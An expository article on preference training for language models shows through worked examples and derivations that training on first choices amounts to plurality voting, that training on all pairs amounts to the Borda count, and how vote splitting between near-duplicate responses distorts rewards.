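# What voting theory says about turning ranked model responses into a training signal

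## From a ranked list of responses to a training loss

Preference training starts with a language model that can already write fluent text and usually follows instructions. Developers collect judgements about which of several responses to the same prompt is better, then adjust the model to give more responses like the better ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as now only one part of what follows a model's initial training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF mostly deals with style and with preferences that are hard to write down.

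Annotators do not always agree, but training needs a single number for each response, so some step has to settle the disagreement. Voting theory, which academics usually call social choice theory, studies how to turn many people's rankings of the same options into one collective choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey recent work that applies the theory to language models. They argue that when annotators inherently disagree, fitting a reward is more than statistical estimation, because it also combines conflicting preferences into one and sets the trade-offs between them, whether or not anybody chose the rule.

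### Collecting the rankings

To collect preference data, developers sample several responses to a prompt from one or more models and show them together to an annotator, who picks the best or ranks them all. The set of responses shown is called a slate, and K is the number of responses in it.

Asking annotators to rank responses has practical advantages over asking them to score each one out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores in early experiments, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. They settled on showing four responses at a time and asking only for the best one. They used four because an annotator has to read and understand the prompt once however many responses there are, and showing more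 responses makes better use of that time.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model family that preceded ChatGPT, is the historical example of training on full rankings. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts. For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine responses, rated each one separately on a scale from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or made things up. The labeler then ranked all the responses from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and training ignored the tied pairs.

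Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on the pairwise comparisons each ranking implies, rather than on the ranking as a whole. For example, "A, then B, then C" became A over B, A over C, and B over C. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine.

The first approach, shuffling all the pairs into one large dataset, made the reward model overfit within a single pass. Pairs from the same slate are heavily correlated, and each response can appear in K−1 of them, so the model was in effect training on the same text repeatedly. The remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item and average the loss over them. This also saved computation, since the model has to process each response only once per slate. Lambert adds that averaging keeps prompts with longer slates from weighing more in the loss simply because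 they generate more pairs. These are good engineering reasons, but they have little to do with how to combine the rankings of labelers who disagree.

Tang and Feng (2025) observe in *Beyond Pairwise* that most alignment methods still work on pairs even when richer feedback is available. They point to a common academic practice that reduces the feedback more drastically than InstructGPT did, in which a reward model scores several responses and the researchers keep only the highest and the lowest.

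### Rewards and the probability of a ranking

A reward is the number a trained model assigns to a response, and a higher number means the response counts as better. This model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number instead of predicting the next word. We write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$.

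Annotators do not report rewards, though. They report choices. To learn one from the other, developers need an assumption about how likely each choice is, given the rewards. For two responses the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another is the logistic function of their reward difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

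Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between rewards affects these predictions, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them. The rewards therefore have an order and a spacing but no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to set one themselves, shifting the rewards so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero.

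For longer slates the usual extension is the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeated choice. The annotator first picks the best response from the whole slate, then the best of what remains, and so on down. At each step the chance of picking a response is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all responses still available (a softmax, in the language of machine learning). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write out both quantities that matter here, the chance that a given response comes first and the chance of an entire order. With responses numbered from best to worst as the annotator ranked them, and $r_k$ short for $r(x, y_k)$, the second is

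$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

Suppose the exponentiated rewards of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1. Then A comes first with probability 3/(3 + 2 + 1) = 1/2, and B comes second, given that A is first, with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The order ABC therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

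### Three training losses

A loss is a quantity that training minimizes. Each of the three losses below is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a small loss means that the annotator's behaviour is likely under the rewards. The losses differ in which part of that behaviour the probability covers.

The best-versus-rest objective uses only which response came first, against all the others on the slate:

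$$L_{\text{best}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues trained on this, which was natural because they had asked for nothing but the best of four.

The all-pairs objective is InstructGPT's. It turns the ranking into its K(K−1)/2 comparisons and averages the Bradley-Terry loss over them:

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

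The full-ranking objective scores the entire observed order as one event under Plackett-Luce:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

The first term of the full-ranking loss is the best-versus-rest loss. The remaining terms score the second choice, the third, and so on. The last place adds nothing because only one response is left.

With exponentiated rewards of 3, 2 and 1 again, an annotator's report of ABC gives a best-versus-rest loss of 0.69, an all-pairs loss of 0.40 and a full-ranking loss of 1.10. The sizes of these losses are not comparable, but the losses differ in how they change when the ranking changes. If the annotator had reported ACB, the best-versus-rest loss would still be 0.69, because A is still first, but the all-pairs loss would rise to 0.63 and the full-ranking loss to 1.79. The three formulas are identical for two responses,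 so the choice between them matters only when there are three or more.

### From the reward to the model

In the original pipeline the reward model is a means to an end. The language model under training, which this literature calls the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with strength β holds the policy near a reference model, normally the version that existed before this stage. If training reached the exact optimum of that trade-off, the policy would be

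$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The exponent makes small differences in reward consequential. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that setting a response whose reward is higher by a mere 0.1 would see its odds against its rival multiplied by about 148. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but which response comes out slightly ahead in the reward model is clearly not a detail.

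Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the formula above for the reward, which equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because only reward differences matter, so the log-probability ratio can replace the reward in the loss. Fitting the annotators' choices then trains the policy directly.

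The substitution works for all three losses, and current work uses more than the pairwise one. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, uses a direct best-versus-rest loss that compares one positive response with several negative ones. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses the full-ranking version on ordered chains of captions for a video. The full-ranking loss has also been used to train separate reward models. Lambert mentions its use for Starling, an early pair of RLHF-trained models. Pairs are still the default, though, and according to Lambert, no single best practice has emerged from the many published modifications of the Bradley-Terry loss.

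### Rankings as votes

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both assume that each response has one true reward, which every annotator perceives with some random error. If two annotators rank the same responses differently, it is because their errors differed. Under these assumptions, choosing a loss is the statistical problem of finding the formula that recovers the true rewards fastest.

Annotators often disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They point out that many of the options were very similar and had no unambiguous right answer, which suggests that much of the disagreement is noise. But some of it may reflect different preferences, as when one person wants a blunt answer and another a gentle one. In that case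 there is no common reward to recover, and it seems more accurate to treat the annotators as voters than as noisy measuring instruments.

Voting theory has a vocabulary for this. A profile is the collection of all annotators' rankings of the same responses, and a voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner or a collective order. One large family consists of the positional scoring rules, which give fixed points for each rank and order the alternatives by total points. Endriss (2017), in *Voting Rules*, defines such a rule by its list of points. The points never increase on the way down the ranking, and first place gets strictly more than last. For three responses:

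- Plurality has the points (1, 0, 0), so it counts first places and nothing else. Most people know it from political elections.
- The Borda count has the points (2, 1, 0). A response earns one point for each response ranked below it, on each annotator's list.

Borda totals can also be computed from head-to-head contests. A response's points from one ranking equal the number of rivals it beats there, so its total across all the rankings equals the number of individual votes it wins in its head-to-head contests. Jean-Charles de Borda argued for this count in the eighteenth century. His contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, considered who wins each contest, regardless of the margin. A Condorcet winner is a response that wins a majority against every other response, head to head.

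There may be no response that a majority prefers to every other. If three annotators rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, compares this to rock-paper-scissors.

When there are only two options, the one that more people prefer wins under every rule just described, but with three or more the rules can produce different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with an example of 21 voters and four candidates in which first-place votes, the Borda count and Condorcet's test each give a different winner. According to the entry, people still disagree about whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner has the better claim. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams have argued for the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari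 and Michael Dummett for the Borda winner.

### Twenty-five annotators and three responses

A smaller profile shows the same split. Twenty-five annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. The order ABC means A is best and C is worst.

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | ABC |
| 7 | ACB |
| 2 | BAC |
| 7 | BCA |
| 6 | CBA |

No annotator reported CAB. The profile is tidier than real data, but readers can check its sums by hand. In real data, it is rare for many annotators to rank the same slate. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, sent only 5% of their queries to five different labelers.

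| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Last places | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Borda total | 22 | 27 | 26 |
| Head-to-head | loses to B 10–15, loses to C 12–13 | beats A 15–10, loses to C 12–13 | beats A 13–12, beats B 13–12 |

Plurality picks A because it has the most first-place rankings. But 13 of the 25 annotators rank it last, and it loses both of its head-to-head contests.

B wins the Borda count by 27 points to 26. Its score is the sum of its votes in the two-way comparisons, 15 against A and 12 against C. Its large margin over A outweighs its narrow loss to C.

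C is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival 13 to 12. It has the fewest first places, so it would finish last under plurality. It does well head-to-head mostly because 14 annotators rank it second and only 5 rank it last.

Each of the three answers follows from a reasonable idea of what it means for a group to prefer something, and none rests on a miscount or a careless annotator. A developer who trains on these rankings favours one of these ideas by choosing a loss. The best-versus-rest loss uses the 25 first choices, the all-pairs loss uses 75 two-way comparisons, and the full-ranking loss uses the 25 complete orders.

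## The case for keeping only the best response

A chatbot usually gives its user one response. If that response is good, the user does not care whether the model would have ranked its fourth-best alternative above its fifth. The main reason to train on first choices alone is that an annotator's top pick is the part of a ranking that most resembles the model's task in actual use.

Some training data have no meaningful order below the best response. In *STAIF*, each instruction comes with one response that meets all its constraints and several that a language model wrote from altered instructions, with some constraints removed or reversed. One bad response might ignore the requested tone and another the intended reader, and it is hard to say which is worse. *STAIF* therefore treats the data as a "winner-takes-all" choice with unranked losers. It also gives a theoretical reason for using many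 losers. The best-versus-rest loss is mathematically the same as InfoNCE, a standard loss for training a model to pick the right item out of a set of wrong ones, and adding wrong items tightens the bound on information that InfoNCE optimizes. This argument requires the losers to be worse than the winner, which they are here because the instructions were altered to make them worse.

Pairs that don't include the best response may also dilute the signal. The best response appears in K−1 of a ranking's K(K−1)/2 pairs, a fraction of 2/K, which is half the pairs for a slate of four but only 22% for a slate of nine. The rest of the all-pairs loss comes from comparisons between responses that the developer hopes the model will never produce.

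In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) generate solutions to each mathematical reasoning problem with eight different strategies, have a language model score them, and first train only on comparisons between the best strategy and each of the others. This takes 7 pairs per problem instead of 28. They argue that including comparisons between a good strategy and a bad one would use some of the training updates to order two strategies when the model should choose neither. A second stage then adds comparisons between solutions that use the same strategy. The fraction of comparisons kept, 2/K for K responses, doesn't measure how much useful information is lost, because a comparison between two weak responses can still teach a reward model something about strong ones, for instance that made-up facts are bad.

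First choices are also the easiest to collect. An annotator can find the best of nine responses with eight comparisons, by comparing each new response with the favourite so far, whereas even an efficient sorting method can need 19 to rank all nine. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 choices of the best response out of four, from 3,603 annotators in five countries. Sometimes people make these choices as part of their ordinary work, so no separate annotation is needed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, mention software that suggests several messages to a human agent helping a customer. The agent's choice of which one to send can serve as training data.

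The case would be stronger still if people's first choices were more reliable than their lower ranks. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that they are. In this survey, respondents compared publication venues two at a time, and only 3.3% of choices contradicted the ranking that the researchers inferred for the same respondent. The contradictions tended to involve lower-ranked venues. This may not carry over to model responses, because an annotator may spot the worst of four responses at once and struggle to choose between the two good ones.

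### What the loss rewards

Suppose that all the annotators see the same slate, and let $p_i$ be the share of them who rank response $i$ first. The best-versus-rest loss, averaged over the annotators, is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}} = -\sum_i p_i r_i + \log \sum_j e^{r_j}.$$

The loss is convex, so it reaches its minimum where its derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to $r_i$ is the softmax probability of response $i$ minus $p_i$, so at the minimum

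$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}} = p_i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_i = \log p_i + \text{constant}.$$

Each response's reward equals the log of its share of first-place rankings, plus a constant that does not matter. If nobody ranks a response first, its reward keeps falling until training stops. The reward rises with the number of first places and depends on nothing else, so this is plurality voting.

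In the running example, the first-place shares of A, B and C are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. The loss gives A the highest score, 0.11 above B and 0.51 above C. Swapping second and third place on all 25 lists would not change these numbers.

Some developers use a different formula for the same purpose. They compare the best response with each of the others separately and add up the Bradley-Terry losses. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, write out this sum for one highest-scoring response and any number of others, and Mohsin and colleagues' first stage uses the same kind of pairs. Averaged over annotators, the loss is

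$$-\sum_{i<j} \Big[ p_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_j) + p_j \log \sigma(r_j - r_i) \Big].$$

Taken alone, the bracketed term for responses $i$ and $j$ contributes least to the loss when $\sigma(r_i - r_j) = p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, or equivalently when $r_i - r_j = \log(p_i/p_j)$. Setting each response's reward to the log of its first-place share, $\log p_i$, satisfies this condition for all pairs at once. The minimizer is therefore the same as before, so minimizing the sum of pairwise losses also amounts to plurality voting. This assumes that rewards can take any value, but MPPO's reward is an average token probability, so two rewards never differ by more than 1.

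A loss made of two-way comparisons can rank A above B even when 15 of the 25 annotators prefer B to A, because the comparison between A and B includes only the annotators who ranked one of them first. Ten ranked A first and nine ranked B first, so A wins 10–9. The other six ranked C first. They all prefer B to A, but their lists produce only the pairs "C over B" and "C over A".

Whether it is right to ignore the lower rankings depends on how much a second choice is worth. Suppose the three responses are in three languages and each annotator reads only one. Each annotator then benefits only from their favourite, so A serves ten people and no other response serves more. But if a second choice is almost as good as a first, C looks much better, because 20 annotators rank it first or second, while only 12 rank A that high. A developer cannot tell from first choices alone which of these situations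 applies.

### When annotators see different slates

The derivation assumed that everyone sees the same slate. Usually developers draw new responses for each slate, and this changes the voting rule.

Suppose there are m possible responses to a prompt, and each annotator has a ranking of all m in mind. The developer draws k of them uniformly at random, and the annotator picks the best of those. Consider the response that this annotator ranks in place j. There are $\binom{m-1}{k-1}$ equally likely slates that contain it, one for each way of choosing its k−1 companions. It wins only if all the companions come from the m−j responses ranked below it, which happens in $\binom{m-j}{k-1}$ of these slates. Its chance of winning when it appears is therefore

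$$w_j = \frac{\binom{m-j}{k-1}}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}}.$$

This is a special case of a theorem that Bentert and Skowron (2019) prove in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*. They asked which positional scoring rules an election could reproduce, on average, if each voter ranked only a few randomly chosen candidates. Their theorem allows any points for each place on the short ballot, and the formula above is the case where the top place gets one point and the others get none.

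With pairs (k = 2), the weight is (m−j)/(m−1). It falls by equal steps from 1 to 0, so it is the Borda count on a different scale. Bentert and Skowron show that random pairs cannot reproduce any other positional scoring rule, whatever points the two places receive. When the slate contains everything (k = m), the weight is 1 for first place and 0 for the rest, which is plurality again. Intermediate slates give rules in between. For five responses the weights are:

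| Slate size | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Borda) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (plurality) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for slates of three, an annotator's second-ranked response appears in six slates and wins the three that exclude the favourite. The third-ranked response also appears in six, but wins only the one it shares with the two worst responses. The fourth never wins, because only one response is worse, so every slate that includes the fourth also includes a better response.

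Bentert and Skowron's theorem is about adding up points, so it takes one more step to reach the rewards. With enough data, setting the derivative of the softmax loss to zero gives this condition for every response $i$:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}} \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}} = \text{average of } w_j \text{ over the annotators},$$

where the sum runs over the slates S that contain response $i$, and j on the right is the place that each annotator gives it. The left side is the response's predicted win rate on the slates where it appears. The right side is its actual win rate, and also its average score under the positional rule.

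A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate. On slates that contain both it and a lower-reward response, its softmax probability is larger. On slates that contain only one of the two, replacing the lower-reward response with the higher-reward one, with the same companions, gives the new response a higher chance of winning than the one it replaced. The rewards therefore rank the responses in the same order as their positional scores, although for k below m the rewards are no longer simply the logs of those scores. The sum of pairwise losses doesn't guarantee this order when k lies between 2 and m, because a slate then produces a comparison between two responses only if one of them wins it, so some pairs get more comparisons than others.

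In the running example, the winner depends on how many responses each annotator sees. If each of the 25 annotators picked the better response from a random pair, the weights would be 1, 1/2 and 0, and the average scores would be in the ratio 11 to 13.5 to 13, so B would get the highest reward. If they picked the best of all three responses instead, A would get the highest reward.

In practice m is very large, because a language model can write a huge number of responses to one prompt. The weight then approaches the fraction of possible responses that the annotator ranks lower, raised to the power k−1. A response ranked above half of the others has a weight of about 0.5 with pairs and 0.125 with slates of four. For a response ranked above 90% of the others, the weights are about 0.90 with pairs and 0.73 with slates of four. So when Ziegler and colleagues chose slates of four over pairs, they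 also moved their voting rule partway from Borda towards plurality.

### Vote splitting

Under plurality voting, two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and lose to a candidate most voters like less. Reward training on first choices alone has the same problem. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response X to response Y. When these are the only two options, X's reward is higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. The developer then adds X′, a copy of X with a few words changed. The 60 annotators who prefer X to Y have no reason to favour either version, so 30 choose each. Y now leads with 40 first choices, and its reward is higher than each of the others by log(40/30), or about 0.29, even though the same 60 annotators still prefer X to Y.

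Xu and colleagues, who use these same proportions, trace the problem to the softmax model's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between two responses' chances of being chosen does not depend on what else is on the slate. In their example, the responses are guesses at a person's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, the answers "dog" and "cat" deserve equal rewards, and the model predicts that each will get half the choices. If the slate also offers "feline", with the same reward, the model predicts a third for each, even though half the population still prefers dogs. When the data show "dog" with half the choices and the other two with a quarter each, the model can fit them only by giving "dog" a higher reward.

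They also prove when the failure happens for slates that the developer samples from a base model. Their setting has two kinds of response, and each annotator likes one kind and chooses at random among the responses of that kind. Among slates that contain both kinds, training favours the majority's kind only if its share of first choices is larger than its average share of the places on the slate. If the base model writes the majority's kind 80% of the time, the majority must make up more than 50% of annotators for pairs, 60% for slates of three and about 66% for slates of four.

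Training is more likely to steer a base model away from the popular answer if the model already tends to write it, because the model fills the slate with versions of that answer. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 60% of the annotators preferred the kind of response that the base model wrote 80% of the time. With enough data, training on pairs produced models that consistently wrote the kind the majority preferred, while training on larger slates produced models that consistently wrote the other kind. Direct preference optimization failed in the same way as training with a separate reward model.

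They then tried it with real reward models on one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators, instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. After training on slates with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each got about 23%, while the single short answer got 30%. The demonstration used one prompt and slates built to produce the effect, so it can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show that using a large neural network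 does not by itself prevent it.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice from a larger slate into several pairwise choices might be more robust. The conversion does not help if the annotator reports only a favourite. Out of 100 slates like those in the experiment, the short answer wins 30, and each win produces three pairs in its favour. An informative answer wins the other 70, and each of those wins produces one pair against the short answer and two between informative answers. The short answer therefore wins 90 comparisons and loses 70. This illustrates the result from earlier in the section that the sum of pairwise losses has the same minimizer as the softmax loss.

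Asking about actual pairs does help. Suppose the 100 annotators in the first example each saw two of X, X′ and Y at random, and those who prefer Y were also evenly divided between X and X′. X and X′ would then score 55 points each, and Y would score 40.

### Merging duplicates and diversifying slates

A defender of first choices can reply that near-duplicates are a flaw in the slate of responses, and that developers can fix the slate. If they recognize X and X′ as one response, they can pool the votes, and X wins 60–40.

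The most developed version of this reply was designed for pairwise data. Voting theory calls near-duplicates clones, and in 1987 Nicolaus Tideman introduced the requirement that adding a clone should not change the outcome. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt this requirement to reward training in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and weight it by how much of the space is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. A near-duplicate then takes most of its weight from the response it copies and hardly affects the weights of the others. They prove that the change in rewards from adding a duplicate becomes arbitrarily small as the duplicate gets closer to the original, if annotators' own rewards vary smoothly across the space.

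In a test with descriptions of Paris, written and judged by a language model, adding near-duplicates to the data changed which descriptions got the highest reward under the standard loss, from those about romance to those about art. With the weights, the rewards stayed roughly the same. But the theory assumes plenty of comparisons between every pair of responses, and a newly generated response typically appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, but leave open how best to do it.

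Grouping is the hard part, because someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as one. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between their embeddings, the vectors that represent the texts, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues generated 20 responses per prompt from each of 42 models. Responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821. Near-duplicates may therefore be common when developers sample slates in the ordinary way.

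High similarity is poor evidence of duplication, though. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas have a similarity above 0.8. Merging all responses above that threshold would pool votes for answers that annotators may see as rivals. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit comments, rejects candidates with a similarity of 0.8 or more to another option, but it uses a different embedding model, so its error rate may differ.

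Even a perfect measure of meaning would not always settle whether two responses count as the same answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. A slate of four responses from this pool would contain about three river metaphors on average, though time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tried. An annotator who cares about the image would see three copies of one answer, while one who cares about the wording would see three different answers and might strongly prefer one of them.

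Developers can instead make the slate more varied. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They then counted the slates with at least one response expressing traditional values, such as religious belief, and those with at least one expressing survival values, which put economic and physical security first. Under ordinary sampling, an average of 15% of slates included a traditional response and 30% included a survival response. The one-line request for diversity raised these figures considerably, to 60% and 53%. But 40% of the slates still had no traditional response, so annotators who wanted one could not vote for it.

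Neither remedy prevents vote splitting between responses that are truly different, which happens in the running example. A loses to either rival head to head, but when both are present it wins with ten first choices, because the 13 annotators who rank it last split theirs, seven for B and six for C.

B and C might be completely different texts, in which case no measure of similarity would flag them. Their connection shows up in the rankings, where 23 of the 25 annotators place them next to each other, but a developer who keeps only first choices has thrown away that data.

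## The case for using every pair

The all-pairs objective also uses annotators' preferences among the responses they did not rank first. In the running example, the six annotators who rank C first now count in the comparison between A and B. B therefore beats A 15–10 instead of losing 9–10, and A goes from the highest reward to the lowest.

The loss is also simple logistic regression on reward differences. It works with rankings of any length alongside single comparisons, because all of them are converted to pairs. Annotators can therefore contribute by choosing between two answers. Procaccia and colleagues think RLHF is appealing partly because people find this easier than ranking many.

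Using every pair also keeps the voting rule the same for any slate size. If only first choices are used, moving from slates of two to slates of four shifts the rule from Borda towards plurality. When annotators rank the whole slate and the loss averages over its pairs, a random slate of nine provides 36 random pairs at once. Every pair of possible responses is equally likely to be included, so the expected loss is the same for any slate size, as long as an annotator's preference between two responses doesn't depend on what else is on the slate. InstructGPT therefore did not mix voting rules by using slates of four to nine responses.

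### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Take one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer response $i$ to response $j$, so that $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$. Averaged over the annotators, and without the constant in front, the all-pairs loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i<j} \Big[ p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j) + p_{ji} \log \sigma(r_j - r_i) \Big].$$

Let each response have its own reward, free to take any value. The loss is convex in these rewards, so it reaches its minimum where every derivative is zero. The derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, which gives

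$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \Big[ \sigma(r_i - r_j) - p_{ij} \Big].$$

At the minimum, then, every response satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

The right side is the average number of rivals that annotators rank below response $i$, which is its Borda total divided by the number of annotators. The left side is the number of rivals that the fitted model predicts response $i$ will beat.

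One more step turns this into a statement about order. The left side is a slightly different sum for each response, because each one leaves itself out. Adding the missing term, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, to both sides removes the difference. With

$$f(t) = \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j),$$

where the sum now covers all the responses, the condition becomes

$$f(r_i) = \frac{\text{Borda total of } i}{\text{number of annotators}} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

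The function $f$ is the same for every response, and it always increases with $t$. A response with a higher Borda total therefore has a higher reward, and responses with equal totals have equal rewards.

In the running example the Borda totals of A, B and C are 22, 27 and 26, and the fitted rewards are about −0.16 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.05 for C. These rewards do not reproduce the votes exactly:

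| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 57% |
| C over A | 52% | 55% |
| C over B | 52% | 49% |

No set of rewards could match all three rows. B's large margin over A requires a reward well above A's, while C's narrow margin over A requires a reward only slightly above A's. That puts B above C, but a majority prefers C to B. The fit spreads the error across the pairs while keeping each response's total predicted wins correct. It underpredicts B's wins against A and overpredicts B's wins against C by the same amount. As a result, the model wrongly predicts that a narrow majority prefers B to C. The reward gap between B and C is only about 0.05, but at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a policy trained to the exact optimum would multiply the odds of B against C by about 14.

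### What the Borda count favours

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, so polarizing responses do badly. A response does well if it is consistently acceptable against many rivals, even if another response beats it head to head.

The Borda count also never gives the highest reward to a response that loses all its head-to-head contests, or the lowest to a Condorcet winner. Every win for one response is a loss for another, so the average response wins half of its comparisons. A response that loses every contest wins less than half, and a Condorcet winner wins more than half. Plurality makes both of these mistakes in the running example.

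Halpern and colleagues also report the classic criticism that rewarding responses most people find moderately acceptable favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. How much this matters presumably depends on the task. A developer might want the least objectionable answer to a question about tax forms, but prefer a distinctive joke even if some people hate it.

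The most broadly acceptable response also isn't always the one with the fewest opponents. B wins the Borda count even though C has fewer last places, because B has three more first places than C.

### From chess tournaments to hidden context

The mathematics comes from chess. Ernst Zermelo published it in German in 1929, and an English version appeared in 2001 as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. Zermelo began by noting that in all recent chess tournaments, every player had met every other the same number of times and been ranked by games won. He gave each player a "playing strength" and looked for the strengths that made the observed results most likely. According to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026), he applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924.

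*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives Zermelo's model in modern notation. It is the Bradley-Terry model, with the strengths as exponentiated rewards. At the best fit, each player's actual number of wins equals the number that the strengths predict, which is the condition derived above with players in place of responses. In a complete tournament, fitting the model therefore ranks the players in the same order as counting their wins.

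Few statisticians noticed Zermelo's paper. The statistician Mark Glickman calls it "far ahead of its time" in *Introductory note to 1928*, and describes the field as mostly dormant for about 25 years afterwards. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. David and Edwards (2001) recount in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser brought the paper to statisticians' attention only in the mid-1960s. Other models of competition give the same order as Zermelo's. *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, a note in *Management Science*, describes a general class of such models that rank competitors by number of victories.

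Halpern and colleagues trace the condition through these authors and through later restatements by Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech. They point out that all of them assumed the results were generated by a Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption each player has a true strength, and stronger players would be expected to win more games. But the proof above never uses the assumption, so the shares $p_{ij}$ can come from any population, including one whose majority preferences form a cycle. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly this form in a 2009 paper on Borda voting and Zermelo's method.

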